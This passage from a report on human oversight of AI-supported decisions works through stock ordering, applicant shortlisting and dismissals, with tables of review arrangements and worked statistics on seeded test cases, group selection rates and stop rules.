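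A retailer can run a new system alongside the old one before relying on it. In September 2025 the Chinese retailer JD.com let a new model order some products at some distribution centres for 30 days, while its existing algorithm ordered the rest. According to *ORPR* (2025), the company compared holding costs, inventory turnover and the share of products in stock. JD.com's managers chose the products for the new model, favouring those for which staff already accepted most automated orders. This kept staff changes to the orders from distorting the comparison, but such products may also be easier to predict. Assigning products at random avoids this problem.

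| Element | Arrangement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | A month against the current method, with products assigned at random | Reasoning |
| Cases reviewed | New products, and orders outside preset limits | Outcome evidence for new products; reasoning for limits |
| What the buyer sees, and when | The proposed order and sales history, before the order goes out | Reasoning |
| Time per case | About five minutes | Reasoning |
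| Authority to refuse | Full for new products; for others, only by entering a missing fact | Outcome evidence for the distinction |
| Appeal | Shop managers can query an order | Reasoning |
| Aggregate monitoring | Weekly stock-outs, holding costs and profit, with and without overrides | Reasoning |
| Who can stop it | The software blocks orders above five times the usual quantity; the buyer on duty can suspend automatic ordering | Reasoning |

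The preset limits work whether or not the buyer is paying attention, and they guard against errors like the £0.01 prices that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention.

A retailer can also test its overrides, because a wrong order does little harm. If buyers propose 200 overrides, it can carry out a random 100 and keep the algorithm's order for the rest. The difference in profit between the two groups estimates what the overrides are worth. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure managers' interventions at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices.

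### Shortlisting applicants

The graduate scheme with 2,000 applications needs more human judgement. Suppose it has 100 interview places and the AI ranks every applicant. Before any rejection goes out, people read three groups of files: the 300 closest to the cut-off, the 100 with poor recordings, and a random 150 of the remaining low scorers. Reading these 550 files for five minutes each takes about 46 hours, compared with 100 hours to read all 2,000 for three minutes each.

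One problem the EDPS sees in sampling is that reviewers often find an error only after it has done harm. Reading the random sample before the rejections go out avoids this. If reviewers find six good applicants among the 150, the scheme is probably about to reject many more, and someone should read the remaining files. In the EU, the scheme must also offer a human review to rejected applicants whose files nobody read. If it has no legal basis for automated rejections, a person must assess every file.

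Reviewers should rate a file before they see its AI score. They lose little by doing this for files near the cut-off, where the score barely distinguishes applicants. In the Washington experiment, biased recommendations also swayed people most in such close calls. In the random sample, ratings made without the score give an independent estimate of how many good applicants the AI misses. But the one trial that directly compared judging before seeing the AI's output with judging after found no gain in accuracy from judging first, so this recommendation rests on reasoning rather than direct trial evidence.

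After the reviewer records her rating, the software shows her its score and prompts her to look again if the two disagree. This kind of prompt improved physicians' diagnoses in a small trial. If she still disagrees with the score, a second person can rate the file without seeing the score or her rating. The EDPS calls this a parallel check and contrasts it with a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision and may be swayed by it.

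*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's rules on oversight into questions that an employer can answer in its own documentation, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. The paper also suggests, in another question, that showing several alternative outputs may reduce overreliance. An employer should test this approach before adopting it, because radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses agreed with incorrect AI advice much more often than those who saw only one.

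| Element | Arrangement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Compare scores with experts' blind ratings of 300 past applications, by group and recording quality | Reasoning; Amazon and Amsterdam found bias by comparing groups |
| Cases reviewed | Close calls, poor recordings and a random sample of low scores | Reasoning |
| What the reviewer sees, and when | The application and recording first, the score after her rating | Reasoning |
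| Prompt when she and the AI disagree | Before the decision becomes final | Outcome evidence, from physicians |
| Time per case | At least five minutes, with no daily quota | Reasoning |
| Authority to refuse | She can change any ranking without her manager's approval | Reasoning |
| Appeal | Another person rereads the file within five days | Reasoning |
| Aggregate monitoring | Selection rates by group, out of everyone who applied | Reasoning |
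| Who can stop it | The recruiter for her vacancy; an analyst outside the hiring team for all vacancies | Reasoning |
| Published yearly audit | Required in New York City | Law alone |

The five minutes are a starting point. Before launch, the employer can test reviewers on applications with known faults, giving them three, five or eight minutes, and see when extra time stops increasing the share of faults they find.

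A successful appeal does little for an applicant if the interviews are already full. The scheme could keep five of its 100 places free until the appeals end, then offer any that remain to the next applicants on the list.

### Dismissal

In the warehouse example, software gives a worker a low productivity score. The safest way to use this score is to start an inquiry, without the software recommending whether to dismiss the worker. The investigator then has to find out what happened because there is no recommendation to accept.

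The investigator also needs other evidence, such as a count of the parcels at the worker's station, a colleague's account or a test of the scanner, because the scanner's faults cannot be found from its logs. She should hear the worker's explanation before she proposes an outcome, while she can still follow up on it.

Twelve inquiries a year at four hours each take 48 hours, which even a small employer can afford.

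| Element | Arrangement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | Compare scores with direct observation of 50 workers, including new staff and those with health conditions | Reasoning |
| Cases reviewed | All | Reasoning |
| What the reviewer sees, and when | Raw records, independent evidence and the worker's account, before she proposes an outcome | Reasoning |
| Time per case | About four hours, with more on request | Reasoning |
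| Authority to refuse | She can close the case, and nobody may penalise her for it | Reasoning |
| Appeal | Someone senior who took no part hears it, and pay continues until then | Reasoning |
| Aggregate monitoring | Scores across the whole workforce, and results of appeals | Reasoning |
| Who can stop it | The head of HR, after one confirmed fault that could affect others | Reasoning |
| Log-keeping for at least six months | Required by the AI Act for high-risk systems | Law alone for the period |

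Nearly everything in this table rests on reasoning, because no study has compared ways of reviewing AI-supported dismissals. The argument for a full inquiry is that a wrong dismissal does harm and checking takes little effort.

The employer should tell the worker about the score as soon as the inquiry begins, even where a law such as SB 947 does not require it. A worker who does not know that a scanner produced her score cannot suggest that the scanner was broken.

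Twelve dismissals a year are too few to reveal bias. If half the workforce is over 50, chance alone would put at least eight people over 50 among the 12 dismissed about 19 per cent of the time. The employer can learn more by comparing the scores of all 500 workers by age, sex and disability, because bias in the scores will show up there long before it shows up in the dismissals.

Six months of logs may also be too short for a dispute that reaches a tribunal, so the employer should keep the records until the last possible appeal has ended.

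### Measuring the reviewers

An outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers may have barely checked them, or the tool may usually have been right.

Seeded test cases, in which the recommendation is known to be wrong, can distinguish between the two. Airport software already inserts images of fictional threats into the X-ray queue at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed each one. An insurer could similarly add invented claims that the AI appears to have wrongly denied. The software has to withdraw each claim before it triggers a letter or a payment.

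Suppose a reviewer catches 33 of 60 seeded errors. Her detection rate is 33 / 60 = 55 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent interval is:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60) = 0.55 ± 0.13

Her true rate is therefore probably between about 42 and 68 per cent. The insurer would need four times as many test cases to halve that interval. Most employers would do better to combine the results of several reviewers and use individual results only for feedback.

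The insurer must also include correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch all 60 errors. Suppose the insurer adds 240 claims on which two experts agree that the AI was right, and its reviewer wrongly overrides 12 of them. Her false override rate is 5 per cent, with an interval of about 2 to 8 per cent.

If the AI gets 8 per cent of claims wrong and the reviewer wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct decisions, she has to catch at least 57.5 per cent of its errors to reduce the total number of errors. The interval for her catch rate is 42 to 68 per cent, so the insurer cannot tell whether her review helps. For the least certain claims, of which the AI gets 24 per cent wrong, she needs to catch only about 16 per cent of the errors. Even if her true false override rate is 8 per cent, she needs to catch only about 25 per cent, so her review almost certainly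 helps there. This assumes that she does equally well on uncertain claims, so the test cases should come from the kind of claims she will review.

If the insurer mixes the 300 test claims with 5,000 real ones, the share of wrong recommendations rises only from 8 to 8.7 per cent. A much higher share could make reviewers unusually alert, and the test would then overstate their normal detection rate. The employer should tell reviewers that it uses test cases but should not punish them for misses, because they may then protect themselves by overriding more recommendations.

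*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to people, as well as on how competent those people are. Even a good reviewer cannot catch errors in claims she never sees. If the uncertain claims sent to the insurer's reviewer contain 60 per cent of all errors and she catches 55 per cent of those, the arrangement catches only 33 per cent of all errors. To measure this overall rate, the insurer has to plant test cases among all claims, not just those in the review queue.

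*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar end-to-end measure for companies that use people and other AI systems to check AI agents. It is the share of planted flaws that both the people and the checking systems miss. The paper reports that no comparable test of those human reviewers has been run or made public. There is good reason to expect seeded cases to reveal weak review, but little published evidence of how much they improve it.

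*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software development, suggests other indicators, two of which are easy to apply elsewhere: how long a typical review takes compared with the time available, and how often reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's. It also argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is too strong when a reviewer has seen few cases. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who has seen 200 has an 82 per cent chance of having met no errors.

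### Group results and stop rules

An employer should calculate selection rates both before and after overrides. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply:

| | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends | 110 | 120 | 0.92 |
| Reviewers remove | 30 | 15 | |
| Reviewers add | 10 | 15 | |
| Employer invites | 90 | 120 | 0.75 |

An audit of the AI alone would find a ratio of 0.92 and no cause for concern. The override totals, 40 for women and 30 for men, would not explain the problem. The employer has to count removals and additions separately to see that reviewers removed twice as many women as men. They may have had good reasons, so someone should reread those 45 files with the names hidden.

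If the employer stopped the system after every unusual gap, it would often be reacting to chance. Suppose it makes ten independent comparisons each month and raises an alarm whenever a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Even with no bias, it would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one alarm in any month. If it waits for the same comparison to raise an alarm in two consecutive months, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2.5 per cent.

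A shortlisting system could therefore have these rules:

- After an impossible result or a known data fault, whoever notices it pauses the system at once.
- After one unusual gap between groups, the analyst investigates within a week while the system keeps running and reviewers read more of the affected group's files.
- After the same gap in two consecutive months, or three successful appeals for the same reason, a senior manager must stop the system until someone has found and fixed the cause.

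The manager who oversees the system should not be responsible for the savings it is meant to produce. The limits on its use also depend on the harm it could cause. For example, an employer can wait a month for better evidence about a shortlist, but not about dismissals.

An employer also needs a plan for what happens after the system stops. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. An employer can test its fallback in advance by measuring the same group differences in its managers' unaided decisions. After stopping the system, it should reopen past decisions that the fault could have affected, because switching off the software does not help people it has already rejected.

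### The trade-offs

More review costs money and delays decisions. If the insurer's reviewer spends three minutes on each of the 2,000 least certain claims, she takes 100 hours and reduces the number of errors by 164. That is about 37 minutes per error avoided, which is little time to prevent an unpaid operation but a lot to prevent a £5 overpayment. Delay can also do harm, since a job applicant may accept another offer while waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests measuring separately how long it takes to flag a problem, review it and fix it. An employer that measured appeals this way could see which step to speed up before cutting the time reviewers have to read each case.

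Discretion lets a reviewer respond to unusual facts, but it also means the result may depend on who reads the file. An employer can measure this by giving the same 50 applications to two reviewers who do not know each other's answers. If they disagree on 15, many applicants would have received a different result from another reviewer. Written grounds for overriding the AI's recommendation should make reviewers more consistent, but no list will include every good reason. The employer could allow reviewers to use an unlisted ground if they name a fact that someone can check, and add that ground to the list if it keeps proving useful.

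To measure group differences, an employer needs to know people's sex, age or ethnicity, which applicants may reasonably not want recruiters to see. It can ask for this information on a separate form, give only the analyst access, and report only group totals. But a total for a group of three people may still reveal an individual's result. The employer could combine several months of results for small groups, though it would then take longer to notice a problem. Also, if many applicants decline to answer, those who answer may not be typical.

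Employers and vendors often resist explaining decisions because they want to protect trade secrets or prevent people from gaming the system. Usually they can tell the affected person enough without revealing the whole model. A rejected applicant could receive her transcript, her score, the cut-off and the main reasons for the result. She could then see whether the software had misheard her, but not work out how it weights each answer. An independent auditor needs fuller access and the freedom to publish findings. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement when it offered to help review Ofqual's grading algorithm. An employer should negotiate the auditor's access before it buys a tool, while it can still choose another vendor.

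### Less review, or no AI

Where overrides make decisions worse, the employer should allow fewer of them and rely more on tests before use, limits in the software, monitoring of results, and appeals. The evidence that overrides do harm is strongest in stock ordering, and results from the 15 firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied suggest that the same may be true of routine hiring with a well-tested tool.

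People who rarely make a type of decision themselves may lose the ability to check it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduling practice without the machine and regularly measuring how many planted faults a reviewer finds unaided. For example, a buyer who no longer approves ordinary orders could still forecast demand for 20 products by herself each month. This would keep her in practice and show whether she has become better or worse than the software.

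For some decisions, no form of review is likely to work. The EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that a person asked to check a computer's decisions in real time has "an impossible task" if the computer was installed because it does the job better. Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do in such cases, but the EDPS calls for a ban on systems that violate laws or fundamental rights and says employers should reject tools such as emotion recognition in recruitment outright.

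Despite Bainbridge's argument, an employer can sometimes use AI that outperforms its reviewers, because it can often check the overall results later. It should not use the AI if the possible harm is severe and it can check neither individual decisions nor overall results. Suppose a firm wants to choose whom to dismiss using a tool that supposedly measures workers' loyalty from their facial expressions. A reviewer cannot establish how loyal someone is, and the firm never learns whether the people it dismissed would have stayed. Seeded cases and appeals cannot help, because nobody can tell which scores are wrong.

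Managers who decide without AI may be just as biased as those who use it, and no easier to check. That is a good reason to monitor their decisions too, but not to add a score that nobody can test. The firm can still use software while leaving the judgement to people, for example to collect the documents for an inquiry or to find past cases in which managers treated similar workers differently.
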